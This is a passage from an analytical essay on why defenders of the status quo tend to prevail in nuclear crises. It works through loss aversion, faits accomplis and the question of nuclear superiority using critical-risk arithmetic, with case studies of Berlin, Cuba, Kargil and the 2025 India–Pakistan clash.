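In the third row, declining sensitivity alone makes both sides somewhat bolder and leaves them nearly equal. Almost all of the gap comes from the extra weight on losses, which affects only the challenger. Most of the defender's advantage in this example therefore comes from a more timid challenger, rather than from a braver defender, as people often picture loss aversion.

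The source of the defender's advantage affects how dangerous a crisis is likely to be. If the defender's stake is doubled, the challenger may still hold on until the risk reaches 10%. If losses count double instead, the challenger quits at about 5%, so both sides run about half the risk. Loss aversion in the challenger is therefore better for everyone than a more resolved defender.

The defender's advantage depends on each side measuring gains and losses from what it currently holds. If the challenger regards the territory as stolen, it sees not having it as a loss. The two sides then face the same payoffs, and the advantage disappears.

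Levy notes that the usual pattern of caution over gains and boldness over losses may break down when probabilities are very small or losses are catastrophic, and a nuclear crisis involves both. In experiments, people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, but they treat extremely small ones erratically, sometimes as zero and sometimes as large. The figures in the table don't account for this. If leaders exaggerated a 5% chance of war as experimental subjects exaggerate small chances, both sides would give up sooner than the table indicates. Nobody has estimated these effects for the destruction of a country, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

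### Whether governments are loss averse

Jervis (1992), in *The Political Implications of Loss Aversion*, was among the first political scientists to take up the idea. Levy drew two predictions from it for foreign policy. Leaders should run more risk to keep their country's position than to improve it, and a state should find it easier to deter an opponent from acting than to make the opponent undo what it has already done. Schelling and Jervis had already said similar things on other grounds. This is encouraging for the theory but makes it hard to test, because if defenders do prevail more often, their greater stakes would explain it equally well.

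Berejikian and Early (2013), in *Loss aversion and foreign policy resolve*, studied 100 trade disputes that the United States started under Section 301 of its trade law, which allows it to threaten penalties against countries whose practices it considers unfair. They reported strong support for their prediction that American officials would be more resolute when trying to prevent a loss than when trying to obtain a new gain. A major strength of the design is that it compares many decisions by the same government, though none of the disputes carried a risk of national destruction. The disputes also weren't assigned at random. An industry that is losing existing sales may lobby harder, or have more money at stake, than one that hopes to enter a new market, so officials could have been more resolute for reasons unrelated to loss aversion.

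In *Risk-Taking in International Politics*, McDermott (1998) closely studied a few presidential decisions. Jimmy Carter had to decide whether to admit the exiled Shah of Iran to the United States and whether to send a military mission to rescue the American hostages in Tehran. The other decisions were Dwight Eisenhower's, during the Suez crisis of 1956 and the U-2 spy-plane affair. Her theory predicts that a leader, whatever his personality, will be cautious when he is in a good position and take risks when he is in a bad one. She uses it to ask why Carter responded differently to the same question about the Shah at different times, and why Eisenhower kept American forces out of both Hungary and Suez.

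McDermott chose her cases partly because conventional explanations did not account for them well. She argues that extreme or seemingly inexplicable decisions are the most interesting ones for a theory of risk. Choosing cases this way is reasonable for developing a theory, but it cannot show how often leaders make such decisions. Her subject also differs slightly from Berejikian and Early's. She is mainly concerned with the willingness to gamble when things are going badly, which raised the defender's critical risk in the table from 10% to 13%. Their trade disputes are evidence about the extra weight people give to losses, which kept the challenger's critical risk down to about 6%. The larger part of the defender's advantage in the worked example therefore rests on the evidence from trade.

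Loss aversion can also strengthen the resolve of the side that set out to change the status quo. Johnson and Tierney, political scientists who argue that bad events influence international decisions more than good ones do, use the American war in Iraq as an example. American leaders inflated the Iraqi threat, escalated the intervention rather than accept a loss, and then decided never to repeat the mistake. The United States had gone into Iraq to change the status quo, but once it was there, its leaders behaved much as a loss-averse defender would.

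Levy did not doubt the laboratory findings. Economists had suspected that they would vanish if subjects had real money at stake or a chance to learn. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, designed experiments to discredit a related finding, that people reverse their preferences when a choice is presented differently, but it survived. In another study, Chinese students who could earn three times their normal monthly income in one session still gave small probabilities too much weight, though the large sums had some effect on their attitudes to risk. The endowment effect shrinks in some markets and is small for lottery tickets, but it does not disappear.

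Research since Levy wrote suggests that loss aversion is less universal than the early findings implied. Representative surveys of Americans, with real payments, found that about half of people will accept a gamble that loses money on average. Experts had expected 70 to 90% of people to be loss averse. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, so it might also be more common among senior officials, though that is a guess. If a challenger's leader were among the half who accept such gambles, the challenger's critical risk would be at least 10% in the simple version of the example, and the defender would have no advantage.

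Levy mainly doubted whether laboratory findings apply to decisions made in government. An experimental subject usually chooses between a sure thing and a gamble with stated values and probabilities, and no opponent is choosing at the same time. A president has to work out the options and guess at the probabilities, and usually finds that doing nothing is risky too. Presidents also act with advisers and through institutions, while prospect theory is about individuals. Later experiments eased this last concern somewhat, finding that groups were about as prone as individuals to several biases of this sort. But the samples remain a weakness. Even the three experiments that Boettcher (2004) designed around international politics, reported in *The Prospects for Prospect Theory*, used undergraduates.

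The hardest part of applying prospect theory is identifying the reference point. The theory explains how people choose once they have one, but not how they come to have it. Levy offers two explanations for why Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait after seizing it in 1990, despite American and United Nations threats. He may already have come to think of Kuwait as his, so that leaving would have been a loss. Or his reference point may still have been his position before the invasion, which he found intolerable, and he may have judged the risk of war acceptable. His behaviour fits both explanations, so choosing between them requires independent evidence of how he saw the matter, such as records of private conversations. Inferring a reference point from a decision and then using it to explain the same decision would be circular.

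Loss aversion plausibly adds to the argument from stakes, but there is little evidence for it in nuclear crises. It would be unwise to rely on a potential aggressor being as cautious as experimental subjects are.

### The burden of the next move

Schelling's "last clear chance" gives the defender an advantage even when both sides are equally resolved. In his example, a driver parks across the road and another driver has to decide whether to hit him. The parked driver's threat stays in force without his doing anything more. But a driver who threatens to ram a parked car to make it move has to be going too fast to stop while the other driver still has time to start his engine and get out of the way.

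In the base example, suppose the only way to challenge the defender is to send troops across a border, which carries a 12% risk of war. The move is worth 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 90 = −2 to the challenger, so it does not send them. The defender has the same critical risk of 10%, so it would not have accepted a 12% risk either. It keeps the territory only because it did not have to act.

How much the challenger is hurt by having to go first depends on the size of the smallest step it can take. If it can raise the risk by half a percentage point at a time, going first is hardly a burden, and neither of two equally resolved states has an advantage. Schelling uses the cars to show this too. The other driver can creep toward the parked car instead of charging at it, and nudge its fender, breaking a light and scratching some paint. If the owner yields, the driver keeps going, and if not, he can stop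 and perhaps blame the chauffeur. Defenders therefore have good reason to ensure that any intrusion, however small, would have to begin with something large and unmistakable.

A deterrent threat can also be much bigger than a compellent one. A trip-wire can be connected to an explosion far out of proportion to what it protects, because nothing explodes if the threat works. A state that wants to compel often has to start hurting its opponent and continue until the opponent gives in, so it needs pressure it can bear to keep up. Schelling gives an example from the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to make him say where the money is hidden. The captive keeps quiet and the mate laughs, because a man with his throat cut can't tell them anything, so the captain tries something else.

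Some historical evidence supports the idea that challengers look for steps they think they can control. Jervis cites a 1974 study of deterrence in American foreign policy by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who found that, with very few exceptions, states challenged deterrence only if they believed beforehand that the risks were calculable and that they could avoid the unacceptable ones. This fits the idea of the last clear chance, in which nobody takes a first step that looks uncontrollable. But George and Smoke were describing a necessary condition for a challenge, not a sufficient one, and a challenger can wrongly believe that it has the risks under control.

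The burden of making the next dangerous move can also pass from one side to the other during a conflict. During the Cold War, many Western officials feared that the Soviet army could overrun Western Europe with conventional forces. The United States, although the defender, would then have had to choose between defeat and using nuclear weapons first. Jervis accepted that this was a disadvantage but thought it secondary, because the Soviet Union would still have had to start the war. Both sides would also share the risk created by the next move, whoever made it, so their willingness to run that risk would probably matter more than any reluctance to move first. His reply seems right for a long crisis with many steps, but it is weaker at the very beginning, when the challenger can keep the peace instead of making a dangerous first move.

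### The cost of giving in

Conceding hurts the defender more than the challenger. A challenger can drop the matter quietly, as China could over Quemoy, but a defender that gives up territory under threat suffers humiliation as well as the loss, and may teach its opponent that threats work.

In the critical-risk formula, this lowers S, the value of conceding. Suppose the defender thinks there is an even chance that giving up the territory will lead to another demand that it would also have to yield to, losing a further 10. Conceding is now worth −5 on average instead of 0, so the defender's critical risk rises from 10% to 15%, while the challenger's is unchanged. The defender is more resolved because it thinks conceding could lead to another demand, even though neither side values the original territory any more than before.

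That expectation depends on what the challenger asks for and on whether its promises are believable. Schelling considers what would have happened if NATO had tried to relieve Budapest in 1956 by advancing and hoping that the Soviet forces would give way rather than fight. NATO would have had to define what it meant by "Budapest". Its goal might have expanded to all of Hungary, and Soviet leaders would have had good reason to wonder what came after that. They would have had little reason to believe a Western promise to stop, because the advance itself would have created new opportunities and temptations.

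A challenger can remove much of the defender's extra reason to resist by choosing a clear and limited objective, provided that it intends to stop there. If a state demands that its opponent stop flying spy planes over its territory, compliance clearly means ending all the flights, and the opponent has no obvious second demand to fear afterward. A demand to stop supporting insurgents is vaguer, because such support takes many forms and is hard to observe.

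A state making a demand can also make compliance less painful. In one of Schelling's examples, the Greek commander Xenophon placed his own men with their backs to an impassable ravine so that the enemy could see they would have to fight. But when he had to drive an enemy off a hill, he left them a way to escape. Modern governments do the same by offering something in return. Jervis remarked in 1988 that the more historians learned about the Cuban missile crisis, the more it looked like a compromise, because Kennedy had chosen to offer some inducements rather than push the Soviet government as hard as he could. A concession that lets the other side claim a fair exchange makes giving way more attractive, so that side will accept less risk to avoid it.

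The defender loses this advantage if the challenger has issued a public ultimatum, so that it too would lose 5 by backing down. Both sides are then level at 15%. The gap between what the two sides would lose by giving way is therefore greatest before anyone has made a public demand, when the challenger can still drop the matter without explaining itself. If the defender publicly accuses the challenger of planning an attack, or boasts afterwards of having frightened it off, the challenger loses more by backing down.

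## What happens when the status quo is disputed or already changed

Every explanation of the status-quo advantage assumes that the two governments agree on what the status quo is. Often they disagree because they count from different dates. India regards Kashmir as its own from October 1947, when the princely state's ruler signed it over. Pakistan holds that Indian rule there has no proper basis because Kashmiris never got the vote on their future that the United Nations called for in 1948. Each side can therefore sincerely believe that the other is the aggressor.

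When the two sides disagree about what the status quo is, the defender loses much of its advantage. As in the loss-aversion example, a challenger that regards the territory as stolen is no more timid than the defender, and its leaders may find dropping the claim as humiliating as the defender would find giving up the land. The defender still benefits from having troops in place and being able to wait.

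Governments are also bad at noticing that an opponent sees itself as the defender. *Hawkish Biases*, a chapter on errors of judgement in international conflict, describes two relevant mistakes. People blame an adversary's hostile acts on its fixed character and overlook the effect of their own hostility. They also ignore how their own actions are likely to look to the other side. A government that makes both mistakes will see a rival's precautionary alert as proof of aggression, but expect the rival to see the government's own alert as harmless.

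Correcting these mistakes would help only up to a point. Jervis notes in *War and Misperception* (1988) that war can occur even when both sides see each other accurately. For example, two governments disputing a valley would both still want it even if each understood how strongly the other felt about it.

### The fait accompli

A defender cannot benefit from waiting if the challenger takes the territory before the defender can react. Such a seizure is a fait accompli, a quick change to the status quo that forces the opponent to accept it or escalate.

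In the earlier example, a challenger with a critical risk of 10% didn't cross the border because doing so carried a 12% risk of war. Suppose it now finds an unguarded route and can occupy the territory overnight at a risk of only 2%. The move is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8, so it goes ahead. The victim can recover the territory only by attacking, which carries a 12% risk and is worth −2, so it does better to accept the loss. Although both states have the same stakes and critical risk throughout, the territory changes hands because taking it was less risky than retaking it.

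The challenger can do better still by taking a little at a time, which Schelling called salami tactics. If it seizes a tenth of the territory, the victim loses 1 by accepting this and about 100 by going to war, so the victim will accept only about a 1% risk of war to get the tenth back. It will reason the same way about the next tenth. A victim that expects to lose all ten pieces if it yields the first has 10 at stake again and will accept a 10% risk. This gives defenders a reason to contest even worthless strips of land, but it also makes them more likely to fight over a seizure that would have been the last.

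Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from the political scientist Dan Altman. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), he found that since 1918 states had gained territory by fait accompli far more often than by coercing the owner into ceding it. Two-thirds of the seizures were in what he calls gray areas, where the border was ambiguous or islands lay awkwardly between two countries. In such places the victim's claim is open to argument, and a challenger is more likely to gain territory without starting a war. In a later article, Altman counted 112 seizures between 1918 and 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018).

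These figures describe how states take territory when they do, so they cannot show how often deterrence works. They suggest that the usual picture of a crisis, in which each side signals resolve until one gives way, leaves out a good deal. Altman instead describes a crisis as a competition between a challenger trying to gain something unilaterally and an adversary trying to prevent it.

Seizures of territory have also become smaller. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, states attempting conquest before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Challengers now more often seize a small region and try to avoid war.

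The argument from stakes does not easily explain attempts to seize such small prizes. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that the material or ethnic value of disputed land largely fails to explain conquest attempts since 1945. They trace many of these attempts to careerist incentives within militaries, where people seize territory to "be seen seizing it". The critical-risk formula treats a state as one decision-maker weighing national gains and losses, but an officer who hopes for promotion has different stakes. A defender who studies only the value of the land may therefore not see the challenge coming.

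In slides published by NSI (2018), an American defence research firm, Altman warns that an adversary who believes it would lose a full-scale war may still expect to get away with a fait accompli. He doubts that clear public warnings solve the problem and thinks tripwires are often the best tool, with West Berlin as the precedent. But moving troops into a disputed place can be a provocation and even a fait accompli. Troops from local allies may also not be enough to deter the adversary, and American troops may not be worth the risks and costs.

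### When a gain becomes something to lose

The endowment effect can apply to a challenger as well as a defender. Once a government has seized territory, its reference point may shift, so that it would feel giving the territory up as a loss. *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect* cites a 1998 experiment by Strahilevitz and Loewenstein in which owners could come to value an object more the longer they had it.

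Under the 1992 estimates used earlier, the challenger's critical risk is about 6% while it thinks of the territory as a possible gain, and rises to about 13% once it thinks of the territory as its own. The victim's critical risk is also about 13% if it has not yet accepted the loss, so neither side has an advantage. A crisis that would have ended when the challenger quit at 6% can now continue until the risk reaches 13%, which puts both sides in more danger.

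The victim's reference point can shift too. In the example of the overnight seizure, recovering the territory carried a 12% risk of war. A victim that still thinks of the territory as its own will accept a risk of up to 13%, so it attacks. Once it has come to terms with the loss, it sees recovery as a gain and will accept only about 6%, so it does not attack, and the status-quo advantage has passed to the challenger.

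People seem to get used to gains faster than to losses, so the period soon after land is seized may be the most dangerous, because both sides feel it is theirs. This gives the victim a reason to act quickly, before the challenger gets used to holding the land. But that is also when the victim's leaders know least about what has happened and have had the least time to think.

Researchers disagree about what sets a reference point. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people's reference point is what they expect to have, which may differ from what they own. If so, a challenger that expects a counterattack will be slower to think of its new territory as its own, and the victim can delay that shift by immediately announcing that it intends to retake the territory. The laboratory evidence mostly concerns mugs, pens and similar objects, so it only illustrates how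 the mechanism could work.

### Challenges made out of fear

The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued in the 1980s that deterrence theory is wrong about why states challenge one another. In the theory, a hostile state looks for an opportunity, and a firm commitment removes it. Lebow and Stein studied ten failures of deterrence between 1898 and 1973 and concluded that most of the challengers had acted out of need. Their leaders feared for their own political survival or their country's security, and thought that doing nothing would be worse than a risky challenge.

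Egypt is their clearest example. Israel had held the Sinai peninsula since 1967, and Stein examined five occasions between 1969 and 1973 when Egyptian leaders seriously considered using force. The leaders talked almost entirely about their own difficulties and paid little attention to how much Israel valued the Sinai. In 1969 they badly underestimated how hard Israel would hit back. In 1973 they expected heavy losses against a stronger army, but they attacked anyway because they found further waiting unbearable.

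The critical-risk formula can represent part of this. Suppose the challenger in the base example expects to lose 10 if it does nothing. Its value of conceding, S, falls from 0 to −10, and its critical risk doubles to 20/100, or 20%, above the defender's 10%. A threat that makes war look worse can still deter the challenger. If war would leave it at −190 instead of −90, its critical risk falls back to 20/200, or 10%. But if the defender's pressure makes waiting worse, so that S falls to −20 while war stays at −90, the challenger's critical risk rises to 30%. Lebow and Stein thought that something like this happened in 1941, when the American asset freeze and oil embargo, which Washington meant to restrain Japan, convinced Japan's leaders that they were running out of time.

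The other part of their critique is psychological and does not fit the formula. Leaders who feel forced to act tend to persuade themselves that the action will succeed, and then dismiss warnings that it won't. If a leader has convinced himself that a 25% risk of war is only 5%, a more credible threat may not change his mind.

Defenders of rational deterrence theory, including Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, replied that Lebow and Stein had studied only cases where deterrence failed. If a hundred governments consider a challenge and ten go ahead, finding desperate leaders in all ten does not show that desperation caused the challenges, because the other ninety might have been just as desperate and held back because of the threat. Achen and Snidal also argued that the theory is meant to predict what states do and can do so without describing how leaders think. Lebow answered that nobody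 can list the cases where deterrence succeeded, because a challenge that never happens leaves few records.

Achen and Snidal are right that a collection of failures cannot show how often deterrence fails. But a few well-documented cases are enough to establish that a threat can provoke, which is the more useful part of Lebow and Stein's critique. Their broader claim, that deterrence is inherently flawed, needs evidence about leaders who were afraid and did nothing. Their findings also support the status-quo advantage more than they might appear to. In an earlier study of brinkmanship, Lebow found that most challengers suffered setbacks and had to either back down or go to war.

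### Berlin, 1958–61

One can see how these complications work in practice by asking, for each of several crises, what the status quo was, who claimed to defend it, how secure each side's second strike was, and who conceded what.

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to agree to leave West Berlin, which he wanted to turn into a demilitarised "free city". If they refused, he would give East Germany control of the access routes to the city. The Western powers had kept troops there since 1945, so they could plausibly say they were defending an existing right. But Khrushchev also had an ally to defend. The status quo was slowly ruining East Germany, which more than two million people had left since 1949, many of them through Berlin.

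The Soviet Union could devastate Western Europe but had very few missiles able to reach the United States, as American satellites confirmed in the late summer of 1961. Despite this American advantage, the Western position in Berlin was so weak on the ground that Kennedy had no comfortable military option. Gavin recounts that in July 1961 Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling proposed that the United States, if it used nuclear weapons over Berlin at all, should use them to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy" and treat the destruction of targets as incidental. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, noted that the memo had made a deep impression. Gavin points out that Soviet leaders could easily have mistaken such a strike for the start of a general war and then felt they had to use their own weapons or lose them.

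Khrushchev let his first deadline pass, renewed the threat in June 1961 and dropped the new deadline that October. Western troops stayed in the city and kept their access to it. Meanwhile, on 13 August, East Germany had closed the border inside the city and begun to build the Wall. The Wall was a successful fait accompli. It stood on the eastern side and took nothing that the West had promised to fight for. The Western powers protested but left it in place, since they could have removed it only by sending forces into East Berlin.

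Each side therefore kept what it already held, and the West also accepted the end of free movement across the city. Whether this counts as a victory for the defender depends partly on what Khrushchev wanted, which historians dispute. Marc Trachtenberg emphasises Soviet fear that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons, while Hope Harrison gives more weight to pressure from the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht. If Khrushchev mainly wanted to stop East Germans from leaving, he succeeded. Gavin doubts there would have been a crisis without nuclear weapons, because the United States would hardly have promised to defend a city a hundred miles inside enemy territory.

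### Cuba, 1962

Khrushchev intended the missiles in Cuba as another fait accompli. The Soviet government shipped them in secret, and he planned to announce them once they were ready. An American spy plane photographed the sites before then, so Kennedy could act while the change was still under way.

The American government saw itself as defending a Western hemisphere free of Soviet nuclear missiles. The Soviet baseline included the Jupiter missiles that the United States had already put in Turkey, on the Soviet border, and the failed invasion of Cuba that it had backed in 1961. At a 1987 meeting of American and Soviet participants and scholars, the Soviet side gave three motives for putting missiles in Cuba: to prevent another invasion, to make up for Soviet nuclear inferiority and to gain equal political standing. The Soviet participants disagreed about which mattered most. Robert McNamara,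 Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, said that his government had no plan to invade but that he could see why Soviet leaders thought it did.

Lebow considers Cuba a case in which deterrence provoked the challenge. In October 1961 the American official Roswell Gilpatric revealed in a speech that Washington knew how weak the Soviet missile force was. The administration hoped this would make Khrushchev more careful. Lebow argues that the speech gave him a reason to find a quick remedy, and missiles in Cuba were the cheapest one available. The interpretation is plausible, though none of the Soviet participants in 1987 mentioned the speech. They spoke more generally of American military preparations and claims of superiority.

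The Soviet second strike was still poor by the theory's standards, but Kennedy seems to have thought it good enough. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) quotes him telling McNamara afterwards that the missiles in Cuba alone "would have been a substantial deterrent to me". His Treasury Secretary, Douglas Dillon, believed instead that American nuclear superiority had made the Soviet Union back off.

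Khrushchev removed the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and sent his brother Robert to tell the Soviet ambassador privately that the Jupiters would leave Turkey. According to Preble and Ruiz, Kennedy had told his advisers that any rational man would think this "a very fair trade", while Bundy warned that allies would lose faith in American protection. Kennedy made the trade but kept it secret, even from his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson. Bundy later admitted that the secrecy had misled the country into believing that "it had been enough to stand firm".

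Which side gained more depends on the starting date. Compared with the day before Kennedy announced the blockade, the Soviet Union gave up missiles that were almost ready, and the United States gave up obsolete Jupiters. Compared with the spring of 1962, before the Soviet shipments began, the Soviet Union still had no missiles in Cuba but had gained the removal of the Jupiters and an American promise not to invade the island. Khrushchev told Fidel Castro that he had achieved his goal, though he had an obvious interest in saying so, and the public retreat still humiliated him. Kennedy restored the position he cared about most, which fits the status-quo advantage, but he conceded more than Americans knew for many years.

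### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following winter, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which has divided Kashmir since 1972, and occupied mountain posts that Indian soldiers had left because of the cold. India discovered the troops in May 1999.

India and Pakistan had both agreed to the Line of Control in Kashmir, but India treated it as a line neither side could change by force, while Pakistan saw it as a ceasefire line through disputed land. In 1984, Indian troops had occupied the Siachen Glacier, an undemarcated area north of where the line ends. Pakistan could have presented its 1999 Kargil operation as retaliation for Siachen. Instead, it first claimed that the men holding the ridges were Kashmiri fighters, which made it awkward to claim their posts as Pakistani.

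India fought to reverse the seizure, although a simple model of the fait accompli predicts that it would accept the loss, because it now had to attack uphill against a nuclear-armed neighbour. Several hundred Indian soldiers died. India ordered its air force to stay on its own side of the line, so the campaign carried less risk than a general attack on Pakistan. Its army chief, General V. P. Malik, later wrote that there was room for a limited conventional war under the nuclear shadow, but that India had to use it carefully. In July, with India retaking posts and foreign governments united against him, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw.

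The defender prevailed more clearly in this crisis than in the other three, since India gave up nothing, and outsiders more clearly accepted the defender's baseline. But neither country had a secure second strike by Cold War standards, and Preble and Ruiz note that neither reliably knew who had the stronger nuclear force. Two senior Indian officials later said that India's nuclear advantage had mattered. Preble and Ruiz reply that nobody can check this while much of the Indian and Pakistani record remains classified, and they think nuclear weapons made both sides careful. Pakistanis still argue about how much Sharif knew beforehand. Some scholars think the planners expected nuclear weapons to keep any fighting small, an idea known as the stability–instability paradox.

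### India and Pakistan, May 2025

After Kargil, the disagreement over the status quo spread from territory to how India could respond to militant attacks. In February 2019, a suicide bomber killed about forty Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. India responded by bombing a site inside Pakistan proper, and Pakistan answered with its own air raid, shot down an Indian aircraft and returned the pilot. In the roundtable that Gavin introduced, Tannenwald saw the crisis as a sign that both countries were adopting deliberate escalation as a strategy.

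On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement. India suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the rivers of the Indus basin, and on 7 May it fired missiles at what it called militant camps at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Several days of air combat, drone attacks and shelling followed. By 10 May, when a ceasefire began, each side was striking the other's air bases.

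Both governments called their actions defensive. India said its missiles were a reply to an attack on its citizens. Pakistan saw the status quo as an international border that India had violated without proving its accusation, so it considered its own response defensive. By outside estimates, each country had roughly 170 or 180 nuclear warheads, and Pakistan kept much of its force on mobile launchers, so a disarming strike would have been very hard for either. The two countries were closer to the mutual vulnerability that the theory describes than they had been in 1999.

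It is hard to say which side gave way. Neither took territory, and both claimed success. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian aircraft, and India later admitted losses without giving a number. President Trump claimed credit for the ceasefire. Pakistan thanked him for it, but India insisted that the two militaries had arranged it directly. Prime Minister Narendra Modi then announced that India would respond to future terrorist attacks in the same way and would not yield to "nuclear blackmail". He was trying to make Indian strikes on Pakistan after such attacks the new status quo, so that Pakistan would be the side breaking it if it escalated in reply. Pakistan has not accepted this, and the two governments could enter a later crisis disagreeing even more about which of them is defending the status quo.

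### The limits of four selected cases

In Berlin, Cuba and Kargil, the side trying to change the status quo gave up its main demand, while in 2025 neither side clearly did. These outcomes mildly support the theory, but all four crises are famous because a challenge took place and became dangerous. They leave out the challenges that deterrence prevented. They also leave out small seizures that the victim let pass, which would count in the challenger's favour. Large collections of crises reduce this problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as a crisis and who won it.

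These cases are also less independent than they seem. Khrushchev was the challenger in both Cold War crises, and Kennedy had Berlin constantly in mind during the second. The other two cases involve the same two countries and the same piece of land. The 2025 case best meets the theory's conditions, because it is the only one in which both sides were close to having a secure second strike, but its outcome is the least clear.

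Luck also affected the results. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. In Preble and Ruiz's account, its captain thought that war had begun and ordered the launch of a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused to consent. If Arkhipov had been on one of the other submarines, Cuba might now be the standard example of a defender's resolve leading to nuclear war, even though the stakes, arsenals and leaders in Washington and Moscow would have been the same.

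Preble and Ruiz go too far when they conclude from such episodes that each crisis is unique and that nobody should treat it as a data point for general laws. They do not fully follow this rule themselves, since they draw from Cuba, Kargil and two other crises the general claim that states with superior arsenals could frighten their adversaries but not compel them.

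## Whether a larger nuclear arsenal changes who prevails

Kennedy and his Treasury Secretary drew different lessons about nuclear superiority from the Cuban missile crisis, and political scientists have continued to debate whether it matters. Jervis held that once both sides can retaliate, extra weapons cannot make up for a lack of resolve. Matthew Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, agrees that the more resolved state wins a nuclear crisis but argues that a larger arsenal makes a state more resolved. His 2018 book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, takes its title from Jervis's *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*.

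If Kroenig is right, the status-quo advantage is less dependable than Jervis thought, because a challenger could overcome it by building more weapons.

### How superiority could raise resolve

A larger arsenal could raise a state's critical risk by making war less bad for that state, as missile defence does in Powell's example. Preble and Ruiz quote Kroenig as calling the balance of numbers "an important, if not the central, determinant of the expected cost of nuclear war". A state with many warheads can use some to destroy its opponent's weapons before launch, so fewer will land on its own cities. It can also do more damage to its opponent, which gives the opponent more reason to back down.

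In the earlier example, the defender's stake was twice the challenger's, so its critical risk was about 18% and the challenger's was 10%. To match the defender, the challenger would have to cut its own loss in a war from 90 to 45, which means preventing half the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war. A larger arsenal that cut the loss only to 80 would raise the challenger's critical risk to about 11%. The challenger could instead try to double the defender's loss, which would lower the defender's critical risk to 10%. That is also hard, because further strikes add little to the loss of a country whose main cities are already destroyed.

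Kroenig thinks that the damage can vary enough for this to matter. He cites Harold Brown, then Secretary of the Air Force, who told a Senate subcommittee in 1968 that the prospect of 25% casualties might not deter an opponent that expected American casualties to be disproportionately higher. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's book, the political scientist Charles Glaser argued that Kroenig had not overcome the long-standing case against superiority under mutual assured destruction. The formula gives one reason for doubt, because each side's critical risk depends on its own losses. A leader who expects to lose fifty cities gains no resolve from knowing that the opponent would lose eighty. Superiority helps only if it saves some of the leader's fifty cities, or if the opponent would give way to save some of its own eighty.

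Preble and Ruiz also accuse Kroenig of contradicting himself. He says that superiority comes from being able to destroy the opponent's weapons, but he measures the harm of a war in deaths, which they associate with attacks on cities. This objection is weak, because destroying missiles before they launch saves the people they would have killed. He does need to show that a state could destroy enough of them.

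### Kroenig's test

Kroenig set out to examine every crisis between nuclear-armed states and found 20 between 1946 and 2001. Some involved more than two states, so there were 26 opposing pairs. He entered each pair twice, once from each side's point of view, for 52 observations.

In his data, superiority means having a larger nuclear arsenal than the opponent. He took the outcomes from the International Crisis Behavior database, a large collection of historical crises. A state wins if it achieves its basic goals. He measured stakes partly by how close each state was to the disputed place, since governments usually care more about what happens near home.

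He found that the state with nuclear superiority was more likely to win. The result held when he allowed for conventional military strength and for the possibility that some kinds of state are more likely to get into nuclear crises. He found only "some support" for the idea that political stakes affect who wins. This counts against the status-quo advantage, which relies heavily on stakes, but he measured stakes by distance, which is a poor measure. West Berlin was much closer to Moscow than to Washington, and distance would not show that American leaders had staked their reputation on the city.

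Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and concluded that he had substantially understated the uncertainty in his estimates of how much a larger arsenal helps. His finding that the side with the larger arsenal is more likely to prevail did not hold up when they coded the variables and built the statistical model in other reasonable ways.

The result is fragile because there are only 26 disputes, so changing the winner in two or three of them can change it. Who won the Cuban missile crisis, for example, depends on the date from which one counts. The United States also had more warheads than the Soviet Union until the late 1970s, so in many of the crises the effect of superiority is hard to separate from other reasons the United States was likely to succeed.

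### Threats to change the status quo

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann asked a narrower question, whether nuclear weapons help a state change the status quo by making threats. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), and again in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, they examined 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Several states sometimes made a threat together, so the threats involved 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them.

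In one study of threats, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded less often than other challengers. The study counted a threat as successful only if the target met all the challenger's demands and the challenger did not have to use force.

| Comparison | Nuclear-armed challengers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 20% | 32% (challengers without nuclear weapons) |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other threats) |
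| Estimate with other factors held constant | 29% | 41% (challengers without nuclear weapons) |
| Estimate for targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% (challengers without nuclear weapons) |

Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons make threats more effective. The figures do not show that the weapons make threats less effective either, because the gap between 29% and 41% in the third row is small enough to have arisen by chance. The conclusion was the same whether they counted warheads, compared the two sides' totals as a ratio or a difference, or recorded only which side had more. It also held when they counted a threat as successful if the target met only some of the demands, or if the fighting killed fewer than 100 people on the target's side.

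Nuclear-armed challengers also did not take noticeably more risks. They displayed military force in 78% of cases, compared with 74% for other challengers. Challengers seldom tried the brinkmanship that Schelling described. Among the failed threats, Sechser and Fuhrmann found significant nuclear brinkmanship in only two crises, between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 2001–02.

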